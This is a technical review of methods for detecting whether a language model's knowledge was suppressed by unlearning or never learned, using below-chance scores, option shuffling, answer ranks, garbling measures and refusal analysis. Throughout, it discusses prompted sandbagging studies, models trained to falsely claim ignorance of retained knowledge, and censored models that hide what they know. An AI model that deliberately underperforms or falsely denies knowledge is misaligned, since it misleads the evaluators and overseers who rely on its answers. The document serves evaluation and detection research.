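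These scores are lower than the formula for $z$ would suggest. Qwen normally got 33.8% in physics. If it knew 26% of the answers and guessed the rest, avoiding every answer it knew would have lowered its score only to about 7%, but it scored 3.0%. Knowledge can be partial, so a model that can't identify the right answer among ten may still be able to tell that it isn't the worst. Asking a suspect model for the least likely answer therefore isn't a clean test of suppression, since a model that never learned the material may also score below chance by making educated guesses.

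The pilot is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because its models were small and were told, not trained, to fail. A more capable model might take the same request to mean that it should avoid right answers, and might do this well.

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested a model on ten four-option questions about scientific findings, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 94.6% of these versions right before unlearning and 47.5% afterwards. Checking only for scores below chance, which is 25% here, would have missed this drop.

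### Avoidance or a favourite letter

A model that favors one letter can score below chance by accident. If it always answers A, and A is right on only 18% of the questions, it scores 18%. On 868 questions, that score would pass the binomial test for avoidance, even if the questions had no effect on the model's answers.

Shuffling the options separates the two explanations. The evaluator gives each four-option question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that the right answer appears once under each letter. If the model chooses letter $j$ with probability $w_j$ whatever the options are, its average score is

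$$\frac{1}{4}(w_A+w_B+w_C+w_D)=25\%$$

This holds for any letter preference. If the average is still significantly below 25%, the model must be responding to the content of the options.

The evaluator should also score each position separately. A model biased towards A might score 70% when the right answer is at A and 10% when it is at B, C or D. A model that avoids right answers should score below 25% wherever the right answer is. The four versions of a question are not independent tests, so the evaluator should average their scores and count 868 results, not 3,472.

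In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) applied a simpler version of this check to the models from the pilot. The study used the same 2,000 questions twice, once with the ten options in their original order and once with them shifted by a random number of places. When told to sandbag (deliberately underperform), Llama answered E 51% of the time with the original order and 50% with the shifted order. In the shifted order, it scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. Because 4.3% is well below the 10% expected by chance, someone who looked only at the questions with the right answer at A might have taken the score for avoidance.

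The evidence from individual questions was much less clear than the overall distribution of letters. Llama repeated its original letter on 37% of questions, chose the same answer in its new position on 20%, and did something else on 43%. Cacioli had required repeated letters on more than 50% of questions to confirm a fixed preference, so the result was ambiguous by the study's own rule. Letter preferences can also be unstable. Phi favoured J in the pilot, but in the follow-up its most common answer after the options moved was D.

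Shuffling doesn't remove clues in the options themselves. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that a small model, gemma-2b-it, chose "All of the above" on WMDP-Bio even when this was the first option. The model got 172 questions right in all 24 orders of the options. It also got 39 of these right in every order without seeing the question. A model that tended to avoid "All of the above" or long options could score below 25% in every order even if it had no knowledge of the topic.

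**Checking whether the model reads the questions.** A model may ignore the questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told two versions of Llama to work out the most likely correct answer and then choose a different one. Llama-3-8B chose option I for 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly what blind guessing would give, although following the instructions should have produced a score below chance. It also chose I when it received only the instructions about answer format, without a question.

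Cacioli tested whether the questions still influenced the answers by correlating each question's difficulty under ordinary instructions with whether the model got it right when told to fail. A clearly negative correlation means that the model still did better on easier questions. Under the instruction to find and avoid the answer, the correlation was close to zero for both models. Under the plain instruction to underperform, it was about −0.37, even though Llama-3-8B gave the same letter half the time. Favoring one letter therefore doesn't prove that the questions no longer affect a model's answers.

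An outsider may not know how a suspect model would score under ordinary conditions, but can estimate each question's difficulty from how often other, informed models get it right. If the suspect model avoids answers it knows, it should score lowest on the easiest questions and closer to chance on the hard ones. Orthey and colleagues describe a study that found this pattern in people feigning cognitive problems. A model that never learned the material has no obvious reason to do worse on easy questions, unless those questions happen to have more tempting wrong answers.

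This comparison can reveal avoidance even when the total score is near 25%, but it works only if performance is uneven. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used a related statistic, which measures how unusual a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is for its overall level. The statistic flagged models that underperformed selectively, but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly.

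### The rank of the correct answer

Accuracy depends only on which option the model puts first. If the service reports a probability for every option, the evaluator can rank all four and record the right answer's rank. For a model that guesses blindly, the right answer should appear in each position about equally often, with an average rank of 2.5.

Suppose a model ranks copper and the other right answers last on 60% of the Tarrow questions. Its ordinary score may be very low, but always choosing its *least* likely option would score 60%, so the model still encodes the answers. On tests with many options, the right answer's rank can also reveal suppression that accuracy can't. Kaleem's birthplace questions had twelve possible cities, so even a model that never chose the right one would score only about eight percentage points below chance.

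The evaluator should shuffle the options before ranking them too, since a model's bias against a letter can put the right answer last. The ranking can also depend on whether it uses the probabilities of the letters or of the answer texts. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that retraining an unlearned model restored its accuracy when scored by letter, but not to a similar degree when scored by text.

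Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, define successful unlearning partly by where the model ranks the right answer. They argue that it should rank neither consistently first nor consistently last, because an answer that is consistently last is just as easy to exploit. Their method, FASD (forget-aware self-distillation), lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer and also trains the model to say that it doesn't know. To test it, they taught models that handle both images and text the profiles of invented people, then used FASD to make the models unlearn 5% of the profiles.

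On four-option questions about the forgotten people, Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 49.17% to 1.67%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 61.67% to 5.00%. The lower scores equal 2 and 6 right answers out of 120, while guessing would give about 30, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If the models had picked an option every time, this would be overwhelming evidence that they were avoiding the right answers.

The models were free to refuse, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. The 8B model replied exactly "I don't know" to 70% of the questions. Chen and colleagues also instructed the original model to give that reply every time. It scored 0%, but 43.3% when it had to name a letter, so a model can score near zero with much of its knowledge intact.

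When the 8B model had to name a letter after FASD, it scored 15.8%, or 19 out of 120. That still looks low, since a blind guesser would do so badly only about 1% of the time. But when Chen and colleagues moved the right answer through all four positions, the average rose to 27.7%, so the low score depended on the order of the options. The ranks in the original order were:

| Position of the right answer in the model's ranking | Before unlearning | After FASD | Expected from guessing |
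|---|---|---|---|
| First | 77 | 19 | 30 |
| Second | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| Third | 11 | 36 | 30 |
| Last | 1 | 29 | 30 |

The counts after FASD do not differ significantly from an even spread ($p=0.09$), and the right answer came last about as often as guessing would predict. Always choosing the option at the same rank would recover at most 30% of the answers. The 5% score therefore came mostly from refusals, and the 8B model shows little sign of avoidance. Chen and colleagues report no forced-choice score for the 4B model, so its 1.67% score is not evidence of avoidance either. Refusals probably explain that score too, since the model's free-text replies received full marks for saying that the information was unavailable.

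Some of Chen and colleagues' results make their conclusion that FASD disperses the model's preference for the right answer less certain. On reworded questions with altered pictures of the same people, the 8B model still got 40% right, even though refusals counted as errors. When the researchers left out the part of the training that teaches the model to admit ignorance, its forced-choice score was 58.3%, not far below the original 64.2%. Lowering the probability of the answer's words therefore did little by itself to stop the model picking the right answer from a list.

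Another variant, trained without the examples that preserve other knowledge, got only 10 of the 120 forced-choice questions right (8.3%). This is far below chance and could be real avoidance, but Chen and colleagues don't report this variant's score with the options reordered. In the full version, reordering them changed the score by 12 points.

Even a score exactly at chance can come from a model that still holds the knowledge. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, compared two very simple models. One sorted points into two classes and was trained, as unlearning, to put the unwanted points in the wrong class. Its accuracy on them fell to 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The other predicted which of three tokens came next and was trained to give all three equal probability after certain tokens. Its accuracy there fell to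 33%, exactly chance. When the researchers retrained each model on half of the forgotten material, accuracy on the other half rose to 93% and 76% respectively. The training target determined whether the score after unlearning was below chance or at chance.

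## Garbled text on the removed topic

When a model has to write out which metal gives Tarrow blue its colour, it may repeat one word or produce a string of unrelated words, a failure that multiple-choice scores don't record. Some unlearning methods cause this on the topic they target, but a gap in the training data normally shouldn't.

### How unlearning breaks fluent writing

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the text. The same probabilities determine both the facts and the grammar, so a method that lowers them can damage both.

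Gradient ascent on the forget-set sentence "Tarrow blue gets its colour from copper" lowers the probability of every token in it, including ordinary words such as "gets", "its" and "from". Probabilities have to add up to one, so other tokens gain what these lose, and the training loss doesn't depend on whether those other tokens make sense. After enough updates, the most probable token may have nothing to do with glazes. Once the model writes that token, it has to continue a sentence unlike anything in its training data. Language models also tend to continue a repetition that has already started, so an odd token that appears twice in a row can end up filling a whole line.

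NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent but shrinks its weight as the old answer becomes less probable, so it causes less damage. The weight doesn't depend on what the model writes instead. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured the log-probabilities that the original model assigned to three answers to a question about one of TOFU's invented authors. The memorised correct answer had −0.007, a fluent false answer from a model retrained without that author had −1.00, and "keen keen keen keen", from a collapsed model, had −1.50. An objective that favours improbable text would therefore rank the gibberish best. Gradient ascent and NPO only lower the probability of the old answer and don't score the new one, so they allow gibberish but don't directly reward it.

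Adding retain terms doesn't always prevent the collapse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, combined NPO with two such terms and merged two of the resulting models. When asked for the e-mail address of an invented person in the forget set, their system answered "6 6 6 6 6 6". The forget set included phone numbers and similar data, and the researchers suspect that repeating a common digit was an easy way to reduce the loss. The system still came second among 26 teams in a competition for unlearning methods.

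RMU gives the model's later layers much the same input for "Tarrow", "blue" and "colour", so that input no longer shows what the question asks or how much of the sentence has been written. The model's answer is about the topic too, so the same thing happens to each new word as soon as the model writes it. This probably explains the repeated and disconnected words. Writing on other topics should stay normal, although *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that RMU models are fragile when a harmless question contains forget-set words.

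### Whether ignorant models write fluently

A model that never read about Tarrow glazes has still learned English and how people write about pottery, and no later training has made it unlikely to write fluent sentences about Tarrow. It should therefore write something like "Tarrow blue gets its colour from cobalt oxide", or a few general remarks about glazes.

The expectation that a model will write fluently about a topic it never learned rests mainly on how training works, and there is little direct evidence for it. Lu and colleagues' retrained model gave a fluent, false answer when it named a book called "The X-Ray of Shadows", but this is one answer from a model trained on many similar biographies. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave both fluent and broken answers. Neither study compared how often a filtered model and an unlearned one gave garbled answers.

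A shared task called SVELA came closer to a direct test, though it used probabilities rather than the quality of the writing. Entrants had to determine whether a model had kept a fact about an invented person, had unlearned it, or had never seen it. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli trained classifiers on statistics of the model's token scores, such as their spread and entropy (how evenly the model distributes probability). The classifiers' macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three classes equally, ranged from 0.28 to 0.33. Random guessing in the right proportions would score about 0.33. The classifiers beat the official baseline, but an evaluator couldn't rely on them to recognise a never-learned fact. The language models tested had only 1 and 3 billion parameters.

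### Measuring the break

An evaluator can measure garbling by scoring the text with a separate language model. If that model gives probability $q$ to each token $y_t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, the answer's perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. A jumble of words has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The suspect model's own probabilities are a poor substitute for the scoring model's, because the suspect model tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability, even when they are nonsense.

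Perplexity can miss repetition, because after "keen keen keen" another "keen" is easy to predict. If Lu and colleagues' log-probabilities are averages per token, as their size suggests, the gibberish has a perplexity of 4.5 and the fluent false answer 2.7, which is not a large difference. The evaluator should therefore measure repetition separately. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) measure how often an answer repeats the same four-token sequence, the share of its tokens that are distinct, and the share taken up by the most common token. They also flag empty and unfinished answers.

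Unusual technical terms raise the perplexity of even a perfect answer, so the evaluator needs control prompts. These should match the topic prompts in length, form and difficulty, and should call for equally rare words. Answers from other models to both sets show how much of the difference comes from the subject. With $P$ as the median perplexity, the excess on the topic is

$$B=\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(\text{topic})\,/\,P_{\text{suspect}}(\text{control})}{P_{\text{others}}(\text{topic})\,/\,P_{\text{others}}(\text{control})}$$

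Suppose a suspect model's answers have a median perplexity of 90 on Tarrow glazes and 20 on other glazes, while the medians for other models are 30 and 20. The ratios are 4.5 and 1.5, so $B$ is 4.5/1.5 = 3. Without the other models, the evaluator would have overestimated the effect.

A few broken answers may barely change the median, so the evaluator should also count them. With 100 prompts of each kind and no broken answers on the controls, six broken answers about Tarrow are enough for a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

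A sharp break in the quality of the writing is stronger evidence of suppression than a gradual decline. A model that never learned about Tarrow should become vaguer and less accurate as questions move from pottery in general to alkaline glazes and then to Tarrow. If an unlearned model's writing becomes garbled, it should do so mostly where the forget set begins. The break may come in the middle of an answer, and the evaluator can find it by checking each token's perplexity.

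### Suppression usually comes before collapse

Developers can often stop unlearning before the text becomes garbled. Makovska and Fletcher studied this with LENS, a set of tests for how far unlearning suppresses a narrative. They tested four chat models of about 12 to 14 billion parameters on two contested narratives. In one, NATO expansion forced Russia into war with Ukraine, and in the other, the United States is exploiting Taiwan and is likely to abandon it. For each model, language and narrative, they ran NPO and three versions of gradient ascent, and saved a copy of the model every ten steps up to step 260.

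Early copies often still repeated the narrative, and late ones often avoided it only by writing broken, repetitive or empty answers. The useful copies came in between. To find them, Makovska and Fletcher used the score

$$\text{SCE}=s(1-g)^2$$

where $s$ is the share of the original repetitions of the narrative that disappeared and $g$ is the share of answers that were degraded. A copy that removes everything but garbles 30% of its answers scores 0.49, less than one that removes 60% and garbles nothing.

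They then tested the copies they had chosen with prompts that asked for the narrative directly, attributed it to commentators, or set it beside a competing explanation:

| Prompt | Ukraine: suppressed | Ukraine: degraded answers | Taiwan: suppressed | Taiwan: degraded answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74% | 13.6% | 77% | 3.5% |
| Attributed | 66% | 12.4% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Contrasting | 70% | 8.1% | 58% | 2.0% |

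Direct prompts, the kind used for the forget set, produced the most degraded answers for both narratives, so an evaluator looking for garbled text should include direct questions. If 13.6% of answers are degraded, about 21 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but if only 1.5% are, it takes about 200.

Fluent answers can also hide wider changes to the model's probabilities. After gradient ascent on the Taiwan narrative, the English copy of one model, TAIDE-Gemma, had a perfect SCE of 1.000, and its MMLU score had fallen by only 1.3 points. But its perplexity on fixed answers from the retain set had risen from about 1.9 to 220. An outsider would need the model's probabilities to see this change, because this perplexity measures how the unlearned model itself scores existing text.

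The garbling rates in LENS are at best a rough guide to garbling on biology questions, because LENS concerns a way of explaining events rather than a body of technical facts, and because Makovska and Fletcher deliberately chose copies with few broken answers. A commercial developer would presumably choose similarly, though, since broken answers are easy to notice before release.

### Recognising an unlearned model from its writing

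A classifier may detect changes that don't show up in perplexity. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) applied RMU and NPO to four chat models, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They used questions from WMDP, which covers the removed topics, and unrelated prompts from MMLU and from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The example on their poster uses GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of Yi-34B's answers before and after RMU. The two sets of perplexities were clearly separated on WMDP but differed little on MMLU.

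For the main test, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers and trained a small neural network to determine whether the original or the unlearned model had written it. Another classifier used activations from just before the model computes its token scores. Guessing would be right half the time. Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, gives these accuracies for RMU when the classifier saw only text:

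| Model and training data for the classifier | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, WMDP and MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP and MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |

A classifier trained only on WMDP answers was almost useless on unrelated prompts (last row), which suggests that the signs on the removed topic differ from those elsewhere.

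On MMLU, text from the other two RMU models was harder to classify. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, gives 76.9% for Qwen and 53.7% for Zephyr, which is barely better than guessing. NPO did more general damage, and the classifier recognised Zephyr's text after NPO 99% to 100% of the time on all three kinds of prompt. Classifying activations instead of text generally gave above 90% accuracy for RMU, even on unrelated prompts. Chen, Pal and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect. The RMU text results fit this only loosely, since Qwen is nearly twice the size of Llama but scored slightly lower.

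All of these figures compare an unlearned model with the original, which knew the topic, and not with a filtered model. This matters most for the WMDP results. A filtered model's answers would also differ from the original's because they would be less accurate, so the classifier's 93% or 94% may reflect ignorance as well as garbling. On unrelated prompts, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation, but other kinds of further training might leave similar traces.

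An outsider usually doesn't have the original version of the model to train such a classifier on. A classifier trained on another model may work, but not reliably. Wizwand's *RMU-unlearning detection Qwen2.5-14B (test)* lists four classifiers that were trained on different models and tested on Qwen, of which three scored above 95% and one scored 49%. According to Paper Notes, classifiers trained on Llama transfer poorly. These classifiers also used activations, which commercial services don't normally return.

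### Finding a single unlearned fact

When a model has unlearned only one fact, its text may show almost no sign of it. In *FUMA*, later published as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Mou, Deepak and colleagues made 258 unlearned copies of Llama-2-7B and tried to identify what each had lost. Most copies had unlearned one question and its answer by gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

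The main test offered five questions, one of which the model had unlearned. In the easy version, the others came from any subject, and in the hard version they concerned the same person. The table shows how often each method picked the right question:

| Method | Access needed | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the answers | text | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Best loss-based method | probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
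| Size of gradients | weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Ratio of gradients | weights | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A gradient measures how much the model's loss would change if its weights changed slightly. The ratio in the last row compares gradients in the small layers added for unlearning with those in the rest of the network. With 50 candidate questions, this ratio still identified the right one 99% of the time, while the loss-based method never did.

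In the hard version, the text gave weak evidence of which question had been forgotten. GPT-4 ranked the right question in its top three 71.8% of the time, compared with 60% for guessing, but with only 71 models that difference is about two standard errors. Loss works poorly because some questions are naturally harder to predict than others, so a forgotten one may not stand out. Comparing each question's loss before and after unlearning raised accuracy in the easy version to 49.3%, but this requires the original model.

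*FUMA* can't show how often unlearning produces gibberish, because the researchers aimed for wrong but coherent answers. In one example, the model moved an invented author's birthplace from Brussels to "the beautiful city of Montreal", a mistake a model could easily make if it had never learned the birthplace. In the same paper, Phi-1.5, a smaller model, wrote nonsense after unlearning even though its benchmark results looked good.

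The loss-based method did better when Mou and colleagues unlearned up to 20 answers on the same subject. Hazardous topics involve far more than one fact, so the method's results on single facts probably understate what an outsider could find. But the model had once known every candidate in the test, so *FUMA* doesn't measure how well anyone could tell an unlearned fact from one the model never learned.

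### Garbled text with other causes

A damaged model can garble answers on any subject. Xu and colleagues' system also replied "6 6 6" when asked which city contains the Eiffel Tower. On 50 common-knowledge questions modelled on those in the forget set, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Unlearning caused the damage here, but careless fine-tuning could have a similar effect. If answers to control questions are also garbled, the evaluator can't attribute the garbling to suppression of one topic.

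**The way the evaluator generates the text** may cause the garbling. Always taking the most probable token encourages repetition, while choosing too randomly produces jumbled words. A low length limit cuts answers short, and a model without chat training may ramble or repeat itself on any topic, as the Deep Ignorance models often do. The evaluator should rerun both sets of prompts with several settings. Garbling that persists only on the removed topic is much better evidence of suppression.

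**Rare vocabulary** can also cause garbled text, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Rathi and Radford's model that repeated "bacteria" had seen few medical terms in training but had never gone through unlearning. If the control prompts had used mostly common words, its failure would have looked abrupt and confined to medicine. A better control uses equally rare terms from another field, although it still can't reproduce the effect of filtering particular words out of the training data.

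A model can also produce garbled text because it is weak in the language of the prompt. Makovska and Fletcher left TAIDE-Gemma out of their Ukrainian tests because its Ukrainian was too poor to use even before unlearning. Topic and control prompts should therefore be in the same language, preferably one the model writes well.

### Suppression without garbling

Many suppressed models write normally. Zhang and colleagues' NPO models do so when trained with a retain term, and the *FUMA* models are designed to. Some newer methods train for fluency directly. A developer may also notice broken answers and train the model to refuse instead.

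Garbled text can therefore be strong evidence of suppression, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Suppose that 20% of suppressed models garble their answers on the removed topic, compared with 2% of models that never learned it. These figures are invented because no study gives real ones. Clear garbling confined to that topic would then be ten times as likely under suppression. Finding none would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.82 (0.80/0.98), which would barely change the evaluator's opinion.

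## Refusals and claims not to know

A model that neither answers "copper" nor produces garbled text can respond to the question about Tarrow blue in four ways. It can refuse on policy grounds, with a reply like "I can't help with questions about Tarrow glazes". It can reply "I don't know" because it lacks the answer. It can give the same reply because its developer trained it to, even though it still holds the answer. Or it can confabulate a fluent explanation, such as that the colour comes from cobalt oxide.

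Wording usually distinguishes a policy refusal from a claim of ignorance. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) similarly sorted refusals into those where the model should not answer and those where it cannot, for instance because it lacks information. It is harder to tell a true claim of ignorance from one the model was trained to make, because the wording can be identical. For example, *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "That hasn't been included in my training data" as a stock reply for unlearning, but this is false for any model that needed to unlearn the material.

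Developers train models to decline when they are unsure, so even a true "I don't know" often comes from training. A model that lacks the knowledge gives this reply when it is uncertain about the answer, while a model trained to suppress a topic gives it when the question contains signs of that topic, such as the word "Tarrow". An evaluator can try to tell the two apart by varying the topic and the difficulty of the questions independently.

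### Why policy refusals are weak evidence

A refusal shows that someone trained the model to decline, but the model can learn to refuse questions containing the word "Tarrow" without using the answer. A model that never read about Tarrow glazes can end up refusing the same questions as often as one that read everything about them. When this happens, a refusal has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model has the knowledge.

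Some models refuse questions they could answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects, put each to Qwen3-32B five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. On these questions the model refused, changed the subject or stated falsehoods, but it occasionally gave a correct and detailed answer. Such details are hard to guess, so the model must have learned them.

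An outsider can't count on a censored model to slip and reveal what it knows. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, so their results don't show how often such slips happen. If a model refuses a question every time, an outsider can't tell from its replies whether it knows the answer.

The reason a model gives for refusing isn't reliable either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals for safety and refusals for ignorance shift a model's activations in similar directions (with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical), and that signals specific to one kind of refusal emerge mainly in the last layers. The refusal may therefore be determined before the reason for it, so "I don't know" is weak evidence that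 the model refused because it lacked the knowledge. The six models in the study had at most 9 billion parameters, but the same caution probably applies more widely. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also notes that models often do something other than what they claim to be doing.

### How often ordinary models admit ignorance

Many models almost never say "I don't know", even when they don't know the answer. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested open models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 69.3% correctly and 28.8% wrongly, which leaves about 2% that it declined. Qwen2.5-7B declined only 0.3%. For five models, between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers had higher confidence, measured by token probabilities, than the average right answer. When prompts invited the models to decline, they did so less often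 for these confident errors than for other errors. A confident false answer about Tarrow blue is therefore normal for a model that never learned about it.

Other models decline often. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%. Models that know equally much can also decline at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.80% of the entities correctly, but Llama made up an answer for 30.00% of them and Gemma for 58.67%, so Llama must have declined about 31% and Gemma less than 3%.

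The spread is just as wide among recent models. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them 194 questions about findings from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained. The two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the three Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Claiming ignorance on half of the questions about a hazardous topic is therefore unremarkable for a Claude model but very strange for Terra.

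Wilcox and colleagues also replaced the right answer with an additional wrong answer, which raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two of the eight models. The researchers interpret the small change as a sign that abstention responds weakly to whether a valid answer is available. The change is also consistent with ignorance, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing.

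**How well refusals track ignorance.** A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured this with what they call the Refusal Index,

$$\rho_S=\text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(r_i),\ \text{rank}(w_i)\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that the model declines question $i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means no relation.

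Neither probability can be observed from a single answer, so Pan and colleagues ran each test twice. The model could decline questions in the first run, then had to answer those same questions in the second. This sorts the questions into four groups, according to whether the model declined and whether its eventual answer was right. Pan and colleagues then assumed that declining and being wrong each happen when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold. They found the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores that best fits the four counts, and converted it to Spearman's rank correlation with $\rho_S=\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$.

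On SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, 16 models had refusal rates from 6% to 93%. The index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for two Claude models. If a model could answer half of the questions correctly and declined half of them, an index of 0.52 would imply, under the researchers' assumptions, that it declined about 68% of the questions it would get wrong and 32% of those it would get right. With an index of 0.12, the figures would be 54% and 46%. Even a model with the highest index would decline many questions it could have answered correctly, without any training to hide the answers.

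A model's family predicted the index better than its size or accuracy did. When the researchers prompted five models to be more or less cautious, refusal rates varied by 39% around their averages, but the index varied by only 9%. A prompt can easily change how cautious a model is, but the model's ability to pick the right questions to decline seems more stable.

These results describe how models from 2024 and 2025 handled harmless facts. Pan and colleagues caution that the index may not apply to safety refusals, and a model with strong refusal training may keep declining in the second run. Still, the results show that a model can answer a question after saying "I don't know" even if its knowledge was never suppressed. To infer suppression, an evaluator needs to show that this happens more often on the suspect topic than on others.

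### Matching questions for obscurity

A model that declines to answer because it doesn't know should do so more often as the facts become more obscure, whatever the subject. A model trained to avoid a topic should decline questions about the topic's elementary facts almost as often as questions about its obscure ones, but still answer equally difficult questions about harmless subjects.

The questions have to be alike in other respects. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. The first prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, and the second is a slightly edited version that can be answered. The third asks about something real but sensitive, and the fourth is a slightly edited version that is harmless. For example, "How can I find the phone number for...?" could end with an invented person, a private individual or a public library. An evaluator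 can reuse this design but not the prompts' refusal rates, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six of their models declined or answered each prompt as intended.

Data filtering makes a topic obscure to one model, even if it is widely known. A filtered model may therefore claim ignorance about the dangerous topic but answer harmless questions that are equally rare in print, which is also the pattern expected from suppression. When filtering is the suspected cause, a fairer comparison is with harmless facts the model cannot know, such as details the evaluator made up.

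Suppose that a commercial model answers questions about glazes in its own words, and the evaluator counts how often it says that it doesn't know:

| Questions | Number asked | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Details of Tarrow glazes | 100 | 62 |
| Details of other real glazes, equally rare in print | 100 | 20 |
| Details of made-up glazes | 100 | 55 |
| Elementary facts applied to Tarrow glazes | 40 | 34 |
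| Elementary facts applied to made-up glazes | 40 | 5 |

Filtering could have caused the gap between 62 and 20, though the gap looks like suppression. Tarrow differs from the made-up glazes by only seven points, about one standard error, so the model may be treating it like any other glaze it never learned about. Samples of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

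The elementary questions, such as whether a Tarrow glaze needs firing in a kiln, are more informative because anyone who knows about pottery can answer them without having heard of Tarrow. The model answers nearly all of them when they are about glazes that don't exist, but claims not to know 34 times out of 40 when the name is Tarrow. The name itself appears to trigger the reply, which a gap in the training data doesn't explain, so later training probably taught the model to avoid the topic.

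This still doesn't show that the model knows about copper, because a developer could have filtered the data and then added the same training. To find out, the evaluator rewords the 62 detail questions that the model declined. The model now answers 23 of them and gets 15 right. If a sensible guess is right a quarter of the time, guessing would get about six right, and the chance of getting 15 or more is below one in ten thousand. The model has therefore very likely learned at least some of the details. If it had got only six right, the result would have shown only that it was willing to guess.

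The comparison can mislead if a model recognises that a made-up glaze doesn't exist and declines more often for that reason, which would hide suppression. Very strict filtering can also remove elementary facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered even common health questions badly, so the evaluator should choose facts that appear in many texts outside the topic. The evaluator should also record policy refusals and claims of ignorance in separate columns of the table, because they have different causes.

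### Whether the claim survives a follow-up

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, examined how unlearned models talk about what they have supposedly forgotten. They tested nine unlearning methods, mainly on Zephyr-7B, and asked whether each model admitted ignorance and stood by it. Their first measure is the share of open questions based on WMDP-Bio that a model declines. After each refusal they asked whether the model was really sure that it didn't know, and told it to reply only "Yes" or "No". A "Yes" or another refusal counted as consistent. Multiplying the share declined by the share of consistent replies gives the refusal rate after two rounds:

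| Model | Declined at first | Declined and consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |

ReVa, the researchers' own method, moves the model's activations on forget-set text towards the pattern they have when the model declines unanswerable questions.

The original model declined fewer than 2% of the questions, although it got about 35% wrong on the multiple-choice version. When it didn't know an answer, it usually made one up. An outsider who knew this would recognise that later training had caused a refusal rate above 60%, without asking follow-up questions.

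Gu and colleagues describe refusal training as a mask over retained knowledge, and this is clearly true of one model, Llama-3-8B. After refusal training alone, it declined 15.01% of the open questions, up from 5.92%, but its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 71.09% to 70.70%.

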